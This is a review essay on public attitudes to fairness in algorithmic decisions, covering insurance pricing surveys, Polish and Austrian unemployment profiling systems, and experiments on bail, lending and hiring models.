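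Their two examples of behaviour-based insurance averaged 0.58 points higher than the other practices in the comparison. All of that advantage came from the car tracker, since the step counter scored 2.07, about the same as the average of the other practices (2.11). The step counter question described a discount, so presenting a price difference as a reward does not always persuade people.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that some people have bad legs or no time to walk, that a step counter misses exercise such as weight training, and that 10,000 steps may have seemed an arbitrary target. The first two suggestions, which give reasons other than laziness for a low step count, are close to what Kiviat's respondents wrote about moving house and driving at night.

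Kiviat's survey allows a neater comparison because it separates three kinds of data from a device in the car. Half of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to use data on braking and turning, but only about 30 per cent thought it fair to use the time of day or the places where a person drives. All three come from monitoring the driver, so a general dislike of surveillance can't explain the gap, although a record of someone's whereabouts reveals more than a record of their braking. In their comments, people often thought of an innocent reason for driving at night but seldom thought of one for hard braking.

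In the 2023 industry survey, 75 per cent of respondents favoured "telematics", the industry's term for devices that track driving. Respondents judged information from the devices in general, so some may have been thinking only of data about their braking.

The Dutch researchers point out that people who rate a step-counter discount as unfair might still buy the policy because it is cheaper. Neither survey measured what people buy.

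### Control or connection?

Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues report that people find a practice fairer when they think the customer can influence the premium, and fairer still when they find it logical. Ratings of influence accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in fairness ratings, and ratings of logic for 84 per cent. Both figures come from comparing respondents with each other, so they mean that people who see a lot of logic in insurers' practices in general also tend to find those practices fair. This could partly reflect how much they like insurers or how readily they agree with survey statements.

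Across the twelve practices in the table, average fairness ratings correlate at 0.98 with average logic ratings and at 0.88 with average influence ratings. Fairness and logic therefore rank the practices in nearly the same order. Where the two differ, the influence customers are thought to have may be the reason. Age was rated about neutral on logic, at 2.98, but lower on fairness, at 2.76, and respondents thought customers had little influence over a premium based on it. The poor neighbourhood was also rated lower on fairness than on logic. Tracked driving, which had the highest influence score, was rated slightly higher on fairness than on logic.

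Twelve practices is a small sample, and some respondents may have taken "logical" to mean "fair", as some of Albach's respondents may have done with "relevant".

The influence ratings also seem to measure more than what people can control. Anyone can choose the colour of a car, yet respondents rated their influence over it at 2.22, about the same as for the size of their town. They may have thought that nobody should have to buy a grey car to save on insurance, or they may have disliked pricing by colour so much that they denied it any merit.

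Kiviat's results give stronger evidence that connection matters, because she asked about the same speeding tickets and credit scores for different decisions. They also give stronger evidence against the importance of control. People choose what they browse, buy at the grocery store and post on social media, and sociologists had suggested that data about behaviour would seem a natural basis for different prices. Yet in car insurance, all three kinds of data scored about as low as race (between 1.70 and 1.80, against 1.77) and clearly lower than sex, at 2.03. In lending, they scored within about a tenth of a point of race and sex. The similarity to race is remarkable because the law has long kept race out of most such decisions, while shopping data has no comparable history of injustice behind it.

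People may give two kinds of data similar scores but object to them for different reasons. They may reject race because of discrimination, and grocery purchases because they consider them private or irrelevant to driving. Buying groceries and paying rent are both behaviour, yet paying rent topped the lending list, so people evidently don't find data fair merely because the data record a choice.

Control still matters to people. It was behind many of the complaints about morally mixed data, and it affects who they think should bear the cost of a risk. *Public Attitudes Toward Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Sharing in Insurance* (Dixon and Anderson, 2024) reports a survey of a representative sample of US adults, conducted for the research organisation RAND. According to Claims Journal (2024), a surprising share were willing to pay higher premiums to subsidise people at higher risk, but only when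 they thought the risk was outside those people's control. The most likely reading of all these surveys is that people first want to see what a fact has to do with the decision, and then ask whether the person could help it.

Explaining a connection that customers can't see may not win their approval. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum gives a possible reason for pricing by house number. A very high number may indicate a large block of flats, in an area where an algorithm expects more crime. He adds that customers aren't told this and see only the price. The explanation supplies the missing connection, but Kiviat's respondents would have objected to charging an honest tenant more because criminals might live in her building.

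## What may the state ask about when it sorts the unemployed?

Unemployed people usually have only one employment office, whereas a driver who dislikes an insurer's questions can try another insurer. The office decides who gets training, coaching or a subsidised job. Poland and Austria both built scoring systems to help with that decision, but the systems used quite different information.

### Poland: points for the wrong answer

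From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices had to sort all unemployed people into three "profiles" using a 24-question form. Eight answers, including age, sex, education, disability and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. A counsellor filled in the rest during an interview by choosing from fixed answers. Each answer was worth 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant lower "employability".

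The labour ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, an activist organisation, won a court case. In *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska analysed what kind of jobseeker the rules favoured. The table shows some of the points.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Woman | 1 |
| Main reason for registering | Pre-retirement benefit | 8 |
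| | Social assistance | 5 |
| | Health insurance | 4 |
| | Unemployment benefit | 2 |
| | Job offers or training | 0 |
| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | No | 4 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own soon? | No, the office should find me work | 7 |

In simplified terms, the software added up the points. People with 22 or fewer went into profile I, those with more than 59 into profile III, and everyone else into profile II. A woman who had registered with the office to get health insurance, would not have come otherwise and expected the office to find her a job already had 16 points, whatever her skills.

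People in profile I could get little more than job offers. Those in profile II could apply for training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and money to start a business. Profile III, for the least employable, gave no access to the regular programmes, and offices rarely ran the special ones meant to replace them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. However, people in profile III kept their free health insurance without having to look for work, which suited those who had only wanted the insurance.

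Officials and employment office staff agreed on the initial points through discussion, without statistically analysing who finds work. A statistician later adjusted the formula to put about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the others, partly for budget reasons. A person's profile therefore depended on how many people the ministry wanted in each group. The actual shares were 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a German internet research institute.

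HIIG also reports that jobseekers tried to manipulate the system and that some clerks adjusted profiles to suit individual applicants. Questions about motives make this easier, because an applicant can change her stated reason for registering far more easily than her age.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office called the exclusion of profile III discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal rejected the rules on data because the ministry had listed the types of data in a regulation when they belonged in a statute. This objection was procedural, so the ruling did not settle whether an office may fairly ask people why they registered. The government withdrew the system in 2019.

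### Austria: a forecast that included sex and citizenship

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began testing a system called AMAS in 2018. It used a person's work history and personal characteristics to estimate the chance of finding work, and sorted people into three groups:

- Group A had a chance above 66 per cent of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months. The AMS expected them to manage with little help.
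- Group C had a chance below 25 per cent of at least 180 days' work in the next two years. The AMS sent them to outside providers.
- Group B was everyone else, and had priority for the AMS's own programmes.

As in Poland, the people in the middle got the most help. But the Austrian weights came from data on earlier jobseekers, so they reflected what had happened in the labour market. Critics' main complaint was that the system therefore reproduced past discrimination. In the formula the AMS published, being a woman or a citizen of a non-EU country lowered the score.

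A lower score could help or harm a jobseeker. Suppose the formula takes four percentage points off every woman's chance in both forecasts. A woman who drops from 68 to 64 per cent in the short-term forecast moves from group A to group B and gains access to training. One who drops from 27 to 23 per cent in the long-term forecast moves from B to C and loses it. So knowing that a system lowers women's scores isn't enough to tell whether it helps or harms a particular woman.

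The Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020 because it saw no legal basis for the profiling. The AMS won its appeal, and the authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025), accepted in November 2024, described the case as still pending there.

### What the 2025 study of AMAS measured

Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the AMAS formula for young adults from published figures and tried it on real jobseekers. They had data on 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, and they tested the formula on 30 per cent of them, about 200 people. The AMS could not send people this young to outside providers, so the formula only had to choose between groups A and B. Scaled up to 1,000 jobseekers, the results look roughly like this:

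| | Found work within the period | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (no programmes) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Group B (programmes) | 280 | 620 | 900 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

The formula classified 67 per cent of people correctly, the same share as if an office had put everyone in group B. Only half of the people in group A found work, compared with 73 per cent in the AMS's own documentation. Given one person who found work and one who didn't, the formula ranked them correctly 65 per cent of the time, so the scores did contain some information. But with the 66 per cent cut-off, using all the facts about health, schooling and children did not make the sorting more accurate.

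The errors fell unevenly on women and men. The published gaps imply that the formula put about 21 per cent of the women in group A and only 2 per cent of the men. Women in the sample found work more often than men, but only by nine percentage points. Among people who did not find work, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to be put in group A and miss out on help. These figures are rough, since 2 per cent of the men in the test group is only about two people.

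This bias is in the opposite direction from the one in the main formula. For young adults, being a woman raised the score by 0.20 on the formula's internal scale. Having someone to care for lowered it by 1.05, but the AMS counted care only for women. A young mother therefore scored 0.85 lower than an otherwise identical young father.

The researchers almost closed the gap between the sexes by adjusting the formula's predictions separately for women and men, but this lowered accuracy to 64 per cent. To make outcomes more equal this way, an office would have to consider every applicant's sex, which is the feature critics had objected to.

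### What Germans thought of such systems

In July 2021, Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, tested public opinion on similar systems with a vignette experiment. Their respondents belonged to the German Internet Panel, a random sample of people aged 16 to 75, and 3,930 of them gave usable fairness ratings. This makes it a much better sample of the general public than the Mechanical Turk surveys. Each person read one description from each of four settings:

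| Setting | Decision that helps | Decision that hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Offer exclusive products | Restrict access to credit |
| Employer | Hire an applicant | Dismiss someone on probation |
| Prison | Release a prisoner early | None |
| Employment agency | Offer support | Cut short financial assistance |

The descriptions also varied the data and the decision-maker. The employment agency's program used a person's past periods of work and unemployment, either alone or together with "information about the person available on the Internet". Either the program made the decision or an employee did, with the program's recommendation or by comparing the information without one. Respondents rated how fair it was to decide this way, from "not at all fair" to "very fair".

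Most ratings were in the lower half of the scale. People considered the employment agency and the bank fairer than the employer and the prison. They also thought it fairer for the agency to offer support than to cut assistance. This difference also appeared for the employer, but not for the bank. People preferred a human to make the final decision in all settings, more strongly for the employment agency than for the bank.

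Adding internet data made a system seem slightly less fair. Kern and colleagues relate this to contextual integrity, the theory that people judge a use of information by the norms of the setting it came from. A jobseeker expects an employment office to know when she last worked, but she did not post her holiday photos for the office to use.

That reading is plausible, but "information available on the Internet" could mean a professional profile, a newspaper article or gossip. Some respondents may have worried about privacy and others about mistakes. The agency used work history in every description, so nobody judged a system without it. The experiment supports a general preference for data from the setting itself, but it can't show which facts about a jobseeker people would accept.

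### What people wrote about the data

Participants also explained their rating of the first description in their own words. In *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, Szafran and Bach (2024) read 3,697 of these answers, 878 of them about the employment agency, and sorted the ideas into 23 codes. An answer could receive up to five codes. 293 answers were too vague or off-topic to classify.

The most common idea, which appeared 745 times, was that every person is unique and that nobody should be judged by what others have done. A quarter of all the codes concerned shortcomings of the data:

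| Complaint | Times coded |
|---|---|
| The data are too limited to capture a person's situation | 600 |
| The data are false or distorted | 252 |
| The data are out of date | 225 |
| The data contain past discrimination | 11 |

In another 222 answers, respondents objected to a violation of privacy. Respondents mentioned privacy and distorted data more often when the program used the internet. They complained about limited data more often when the program decided alone, perhaps because an employee can ask a question that the program can't.

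One respondent wrote that a long gap in someone's work history might be "a 3-year cancer illness or parental leave". Kiviat's American respondents similarly complained that people move house for very different reasons. An employment office could ask the reason for a gap, but it would then have to record that a jobseeker had cancer. Fixed answers don't solve the problem either. The Polish form listed 22 possible obstacles to returning to work, but a jobseeker's obstacle could still be missing or need explaining.

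Only 11 answers mentioned past discrimination in the data, the main criticism of AMAS. This doesn't show that Germans are indifferent to it. The descriptions didn't mention sex or origin, people write down what comes to mind first, and most had no reason to think about how the program was built. In 134 answers, people did worry that such systems would shut some people out of jobs, credit or help.

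Szafran and Bach found little difference between the four settings. People made the same complaints whether the program was sorting bank customers or jobseekers, so probably many of them were reacting to the idea of a computer comparing people at all.

There is little evidence on how people judge individual features used to sort the unemployed. The most relevant ratings come from Albach's small unemployment-aid group, who judged ten features from the Polish system and did not agree strongly on any of them. The ten did not include the reason for registering, perhaps the most contentious question on the Polish form. Neither Albach nor the German researchers asked whether an employment office may use citizenship or count care duties only for women.

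### Who deserves a place?

In 126 of the German answers, people wrote that decisions should reward merit. Some thought that a person who stays unemployed out of laziness should get no benefits. This idea appeared more often when the decision would hurt someone. It suggests that some people want a system to measure how deserving a person is, as well as their chances.

Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026), in *Utility on the brain*, brought deservingness into an experiment on job coaching. In March 2024 they presented 109 science and engineering students in Zurich with an imaginary American employment agency. The agency coached everyone whom its model expected to find work afterwards. Coaching cost $10,000 per person, and nobody could find work without it. The paper's percentages imply these results for every 100 white and 100 Black jobseekers:

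| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Coached and found work | 69 | 46 |
| Coached but found no work | 19 | 21 |
| Not coached, but would have found work with coaching | 4 | 7 |
| Not coached, and would not have found work anyway | 8 | 26 |

The students had to choose how to compare the two groups. About half chose directly from four formulas. The other 55 first decided who benefits from coaching, and then whether everyone deserves the same average benefit or only those who would find work after being coached. The argument for including only those people was that coaching anyone else wastes money.

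The size of the racial gap depends heavily on which jobseekers are compared. If a person benefits only by being coached and finding work, 69 per cent of white jobseekers and 46 per cent of Black jobseekers benefit, a gap of 23 points. Among those who could find work with coaching, 69 out of 73 white jobseekers and 46 out of 53 Black jobseekers benefit, or about 95 and 87 per cent, a gap of 8 points. (The paper gives 78 and 69 per cent for this comparison, but those numbers match the share of coached people who found work.) The gap is smaller because the second comparison leaves out people coaching would not help, and more of them are Black.

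Of the 55 students who answered guided questions, 31 chose to count only people who would find work, compared with 17 of the 54 students without this guidance. But someone answering the guided questions at random would make that choice half the time, and 31 of 55 is close enough to half that the result could come from guessing or from an even split of opinion. The increase therefore doesn't show that thinking about deservingness changed anyone's mind.

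The experiment also used "deserving" in an unusual sense, to mean that coaching would work for the jobseeker. Kandul and colleagues left merit, effort and need to future research. They asked the students for opinions about outcomes, so the students never judged which facts about a jobseeker the model should use.

### Helping the neediest or helping where it works

An office with one coaching place might want to give it to the person with the worst prospects or to the person for whom it would make the most difference. These can be different people, as three invented jobseekers show:

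| | Chance of work without coaching | Chance with coaching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Ben | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Cora | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

Cora needs help most, and Ben gains most from it. If the office only wants a high success rate among the people it coaches, it will choose Ana, who hardly needs coaching. The Zurich experiment avoided this problem by assuming that nobody finds work without coaching, so anyone who found work afterwards had gained from it.

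The two aims require partly different information. To find Cora, the office needs signs of poor prospects, such as long unemployment, illness or a region with few jobs. If need includes hardship at home, the office should also ask about debts and children, even if these don't help predict whether she will find work. To find Ben, it needs to know what keeps him from getting a job and whether coaching can fix it. He may, for example, be a qualified electrician who does badly in interviews.

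Some features matter for both aims but can raise a person's priority under one and lower it under the other. A serious disability may be a reason to put someone first if the office prioritizes need, and a reason to pass them over if it thinks coaching rarely helps people with that disability. Survey respondents asked whether it is fair to use disability aren't told which of these the office will do. That may partly explain why Albach's respondents agreed so little about it. It also complicates the finding that people consider relevant features fair, because relevance depends on the goal, and people may have different goals in mind.

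Gain is harder to measure than need, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without coaching. AMAS did not try to measure it, and its scores instead estimated a person's chance of employment, assuming caseworkers would keep giving help as before. Achterhold and colleagues note that withholding help to collect better data would be unethical. But an office with more suitable applicants than places could assign the places by lottery and later compare the people who got one with those who did not.

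Such a comparison could also test the Polish questions about motives. If people who register only for health insurance gain little from training because they don't turn up, knowing why they registered would help an office spend its money well. If they gain as much as anyone else, the four points only penalize them for wanting insurance.

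## Do people judge the process apart from the outcome?

The evidence is mixed on whether people consider who a feature harms when they judge its fairness. In the 2017 bail survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's beliefs about whether a feature harms a protected group had no measurable effect on whether they called it fair. In the 2016 ratings, however, approval of most features fell by more than ten points when people were asked to suppose that using the feature would get Black people rated high risk more often.

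### Guesses and facts

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the bail survey may have missed a real effect. Its estimate for harm to a group was an odds ratio of 0.95 per point on the answer scale. Moving six points, from the lowest answer to the highest, would therefore lower a 50 per cent chance of calling a feature fair to 42 per cent. That drop of eight percentage points is fairly close to the drops in 2016, but it was not statistically significant.

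A second reason is that the bail respondents reported their own beliefs, whereas the 2016 respondents had to accept a fact. In their work on procedurally fair predictors, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that people understand quite well whether a feature is private or relevant but are bad at predicting how it will affect decisions.

An invented example shows how this could produce both results. Suppose 100 people judge whether a bail program may consider unemployment. Sixty approve in any case, 25 never approve, and 15 approve unless they learn that it hurts Black defendants. None of them knows whether it does, so when a researcher asks, they guess, and half say yes and half say no. Approval is 75 per cent in both groups, so a regression shows no link between beliefs about harm and approval. But if the researcher tells all 100 that it does hurt Black defendants, approval falls to 60 per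 cent.

This explanation should apply less well to race, since many people seem to assume already that using it will hurt Black defendants. But the 2017 bail survey didn't include race, so for most of the features it covered, people had little reason to know how using them would affect different groups.

Politeness towards the researchers may explain some of the drop in 2016, but it can't explain why support also changed with the release figures in the experiment by Nyarko and colleagues, where different people saw different figures. Most likely, people care about results but seldom know them when they judge a feature.

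### Two borrowers and $50,000

Researchers have also shown people the results directly and asked which are fair. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, described a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it to start a business. The applicants differed only in their "loan repayment rate". Participants rated three ways to divide the money, from 1 (not fair at all) to 9 (completely fair). Each participant saw one of these four pairs:

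| Repayment rates | Equal split | Split in proportion to the rates | All to the better applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $25,000 each | $26,190 and $23,810 | $50,000 and $0 |
| 70% and 40% | $25,000 each | $31,818 and $18,182 | $50,000 and $0 |
| 90% and 10% | $25,000 each | $45,000 and $5,000 | $50,000 and $0 |
| 100% and 20% | $25,000 each | $41,667 and $8,333 | $50,000 and $0 |

In March 2018, 200 Mechanical Turk workers rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair of applicants. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, but only for the two pairs with the closest rates. When the rates were 55 and 50 per cent, they rated the equal split fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate.

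Saxena and colleagues conclude that people prefer "calibrated fairness", which means giving people resources in proportion to merit (a different idea from the calibration of risk scores). But the proportional split was also the compromise in every row of the table, and people often like compromises. The split also makes little sense as a way to lend money. Someone who needs $50,000 to open a shop may be unable to do anything with $8,333, and a lender would normally refuse an applicant if it expected four in five such loans to go unpaid.

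In April 2018 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,800 other workers, this time describing one applicant as a Black man and the other as a white man. Participants again rated the proportional split fairest. For the two pairs with the widest gaps, they thought it fairer to give everything to the better applicant than to split the money equally, but only when the better applicant was Black. When he was white, they rated the two decisions about equally fair.

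The researchers see some support for affirmative action in this. But a significant difference in one version and none in the other is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two versions. If the effect is real, people judge a distribution not only by the amounts but also by who receives the money and, presumably, what has happened to people like the recipient before.

### Which algorithm discriminates more?

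The mathematical criteria for outcome fairness compare groups of people. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which criterion ordinary people follow. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each worker saw up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose the one in each pair that was "more discriminatory".

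For every pair, the screen showed the same ten people, with their race and sex, what had really happened to them and what each algorithm had predicted. The two algorithms always made the same number of mistakes. After each answer, a program picked the next pair that would best distinguish between four criteria. It used the answers to estimate which criterion a person was following. This simplified, invented pair shows how two criteria can conflict:

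| | Algorithm X | Algorithm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely to reoffend, group A | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Flagged as likely to reoffend, group B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrongly flagged, group A | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Wrongly flagged, group B | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Correct predictions overall | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Three people in group A reoffend and one in group B does. Someone who wants equal numbers flagged in both groups will call Y more discriminatory, while someone who wants innocent people in both groups to have the same risk of being wrongly flagged will say X is.

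The researchers expected people to want equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. Instead, the program matched 80 per cent of people in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario with statistical parity, which here means flagging an equal share of each group. No other criterion matched more than 4 per cent, and the remaining participants fitted none of the four criteria.

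Statistical parity is also the easiest criterion to apply to a picture of ten people, because it only requires counting the flags. One participant matched with it wrote that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning who had reoffended. To check whether people were just avoiding difficult arithmetic, Srivastava and colleagues showed another, smaller group of participants the gaps already calculated. Statistical parity still matched 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The paper reports a majority in both scenarios, which is wrong for cancer.

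In a separate question, the algorithms differed in accuracy. One was right for 99 per cent of men and 89 per cent of women, another for 92 and 90 per cent, and the last for 86 per cent of both. More people chose the most accurate algorithm for skin cancer screening than for predicting flu symptoms, and more chose it for setting jail time than for setting bail. Srivastava and colleagues see this as a choice between accuracy and equality, but the perfectly equal algorithm is the least accurate for women as well as for men, so someone could reject it out of concern for women.

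### Equal errors or a colour-blind model

*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) came closest to making people choose between a fair process and a fair outcome. In the study, 502 Mechanical Turk workers read that a city was considering a computer model for bail decisions about people charged with non-violent crimes. Each worker compared two models, each good in one respect and bad in another.

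| Property | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% for both races | 79% for one race, 53% for the other |
| Share granted bail | 53% for both | 65% and 41% |
| Share mistakenly denied bail | 35% for both | 45% and 24% |
| Use of race | Model doesn't know the defendant's race | Model knows it |

The properties could be paired in six ways. For each pair, half the workers saw figures that disadvantaged Black defendants and half saw figures that disadvantaged white defendants. This made 12 versions, with roughly 40 people in each.

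The clearest preference was for equal rates of mistaken denial over equal accuracy. When the inequality hurt Black defendants, 57 per cent preferred the model with equal rates of mistaken denial and 18 per cent preferred the one with equal accuracy. When it hurt white defendants, the figures were 54 and 15 per cent. COMPAS had equal accuracy but unequal rates of mistakes, which Harrison and colleagues suggest may partly explain public anger about COMPAS.

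When participants chose between a model that ignored race but made more mistakes about one group and a model that considered race but made equally many mistakes about both, neither was significantly more popular. At least 24 per cent chose each. In the survey by Nyarko and colleagues a few months later, 90 per cent of those who knew nothing about the results preferred a race-blind tool. The samples and questions differ, but the contrast suggests that many people will give up a race-blind process if they see that it produces unequal mistakes.

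Participants' judgments of individual models also seemed to depend on the outcome. One model ignored race and granted bail to 65 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. About four in five participants called it mostly or completely fair. When the process was described the same way but the two figures were swapped, participants did not lean towards calling the model fair. Only about 40 people rated each version.

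Some participants also inferred the process from the outcome. One wrote of a model with unequal bail rates, "It states that race is not a factor, but clearly it is". Comments like this made up about 6 per cent of responses to race-blind models with a disparity. These participants can't have judged the process separately from the outcome, because they didn't believe what the researchers had told them about the process.

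### Why the studies disagree

Srivastava's participants seemed to want equal numbers of people flagged, while Harrison's seemed to want equal rates of mistakes. One version of Harrison's experiment asked participants to weigh these two goals against each other. When white defendants were at a disadvantage, 47 per cent preferred equal rates of mistaken denial and 16 per cent preferred equal rates of bail. Participants showed no significant preference when Black defendants were at a disadvantage.

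The studies offered people different choices. Srivastava's main experiment tested four criteria, but not equal rates of false alarms. The researchers tested that criterion only in an additional experiment that left out statistical parity, so their participants never compared the two studies' winning criteria directly. In the additional experiment, the researchers could not confidently match most people with any criterion, which suggests that most of Srivastava's participants were not looking for equal rates of false alarms.

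The participants' tasks also differed. Harrison's participants saw a graph of the share of defendants "mistakenly denied bail", a label that names both the error and the people it harms. Srivastava's participants had to find such errors themselves among the ten people. In an online experiment with 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed that how researchers display results affects ratings (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*).

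The word "discriminatory" may have mattered as well. In Harrison's experiment, 39 per cent of participants rated at least one model as no more than somewhat biased but also no more than somewhat fair. Some of them objected to high error rates that were the same for both races. A model that wrongly jails 35 per cent of the defendants of each race who would have come to court harms many people, even though it treats the races alike. Someone judging only whether that model was discriminatory would accept it, even if they might consider it unfair.

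Saxena's result doesn't conflict with either of the others, because someone who favors dividing money between two people in proportion to merit could hold many different views about how often a court should make mistakes about people of each race. None of these studies has found a single definition of outcome fairness that the public holds, and their disagreement is a reason to doubt that most people have one.

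### The algorithm that failed me

All these participants judged decisions about other people, but *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) gave participants a stake in the decision. In January and February 2019, the researchers told Mechanical Turk workers about a new algorithm for awarding the site's "master" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. The workers submitted their worker ID and were told whether they had passed. In fact, the researchers had invented the algorithm and chosen the results at random, as they explained at the end.

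Workers who "failed" rated the algorithm's fairness 1.04 points lower on a seven-point scale than those who "passed". The researchers also varied the table of error rates that workers saw. In the biased version, the error rate was 10.7 per cent for women and 2.6 per cent for men, with large gaps by race and age too. In the unbiased version, it was around 6.4 per cent for every group. Seeing the biased table lowered ratings by 0.41 points, less than half as much as failing did.

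A worker who expected to pass and then failed had some evidence that the algorithm made mistakes, and the fairness scale included a question about mistakes. The lower ratings from workers who failed therefore don't necessarily show that people care more about themselves than about justice. But mistakes can't explain the whole effect, because failing also lowered the ratings given by workers who had expected to fail. The comparison with bias is less solid, because the biased algorithm made fewer mistakes about white workers than the unbiased one did (0.7 against 6.5 per cent), so some participants may have liked it for being more accurate about people like them.

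The researchers also varied who built the algorithm, whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules, whether the organisation published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. Together these differences in process explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, but they did affect how people reacted to bias. For an undisclosed, rule-based algorithm without human review, bias lowered ratings by about 1.07 points if an outside company had built it and by only 0.10 if the organisation's own computer scientists had. Perhaps people see a bad result as carelessness by a contractor but as an honest mistake by the organisation's own staff.

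Learning about bias doesn't always lower fairness ratings. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024) describes experiments in which people could improve their qualifications and choose whether to keep dealing with a model. In one experiment, the model's bias had no reliable effect on how fair people thought it was, even when it was against their own group.

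### When groups differ to begin with

People may also excuse an unequal result if they think they know its cause. One possible cause is a difference in base rates, which can make prediction easier for one group than for another. If 5 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another have a disease, a useless test that always gives the result "healthy" is correct for 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second.

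Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied this problem with a program that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". They thought base rates would confuse participants, so they showed how accurate a program was when trained on one race alone. In one example, that was 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B. Participants then rated the fairness of three programs trained on both races:

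| Program | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal, as before | 88% | 78% |

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate programs were equally accurate or when they knew nothing about those programs. When the separate programs differed in accuracy, participants on average gave the highest ratings to the program that kept the difference. This is odd, because the program that was 88 per cent accurate for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. It is less certain that participants rated the unequal program above this one than that they rated it above the program that gave both races the average accuracy.

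Tong and colleagues think participants saw the original gap as legitimate and used it as a reference point. The answers also depended on the amount of training data. When accuracy was higher for the race with less data, participants usually showed a clear preference for the unequal program, since a lack of data could not explain the lower accuracy for the other race. The preference was too small to be sure of when accuracy was higher for the race with more data. People seem more willing to accept a gap when they think the task itself is harder for one group than when they suspect someone collected too little data about that group.

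Alternatively, participants may have distrusted the offer of 88 per cent for everyone. They had just read that a program trained on Race B reached only 78 per cent, and may have wondered what had happened to the ten-point gap. The sample is also unusual. The researchers recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data science groups between November 2023 and January 2024, and kept 85 of the 380 people who started the survey. Fifty-two of the 85 said they knew a fair amount or a lot about machine learning. Unlike most respondents in the other surveys, they would know what an imbalance in training data does.

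### Accuracy before equality in insurance

From April to August 2025, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 777 people in the United States about trade-offs (*People can change, and patterns can be broken*, 2026). Each person read about one use of an automated system: setting health insurance premiums based on the risk of heart disease, screening job applicants, setting prison sentences or setting mortgage rates.

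One question asked people to choose among four systems, ranging from one that strongly favours brunettes but otherwise gives correct results to one that favours nobody but gives highly incorrect results. For insurance, 78 per cent chose one of the two more accurate systems, including 45 per cent who chose the most accurate and most biased one. The share choosing either of those two systems was 80 per cent for prison sentences, 75 per cent for mortgages and 68 per cent for hiring.

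These figures don't show that three quarters of Americans would accept racial bias in exchange for accuracy. Brunettes have no history of exclusion from health insurance, and the question was about favouring them, not charging everyone else more. Some participants said they minded favouritism less than the mistreatment of a group. In 2016, most people called using race unfair even if it improved accuracy.

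Many participants also didn't think they were giving up fairness. One wrote that if low-risk clients pay too much because of errors, it "is not fair to anyone". In their view, an insurer is unfair to a healthy person if it charges her for a heart condition she doesn't have, whatever it does for other groups. The group criteria would not capture this complaint if the insurer made the mistake equally often in every group.

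When participants weighed fairness against privacy, their answers varied more between domains. In hiring, 76 per cent put equal treatment ahead of privacy, which meant keeping staff from finding out whose records had trained the system. In insurance, 54 per cent put privacy first. The sensitive records concerned criminal history in hiring and mental health in insurance, so the difference may have more to do with the type of information than the type of decision. Several participants thought an employer should know about a criminal record anyway.

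### Is an appeal worth more when mistakes are common?

If people want a fair process only because it prevents bad results, they should care about it more when bad results are frequent. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested this prediction with a conjoint experiment on 1,919 American jobseekers (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026). They published their plan on 17 June 2026, before examining the data.

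Each jobseeker chose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who made the decision and in whether they wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. They also differed in whether applicants got an explanation, could ask for a human from the start, could have a human review a rejection, and had the protection of an independent check for bias. The researchers set each attribute at random, with these results:

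| Change | Added chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
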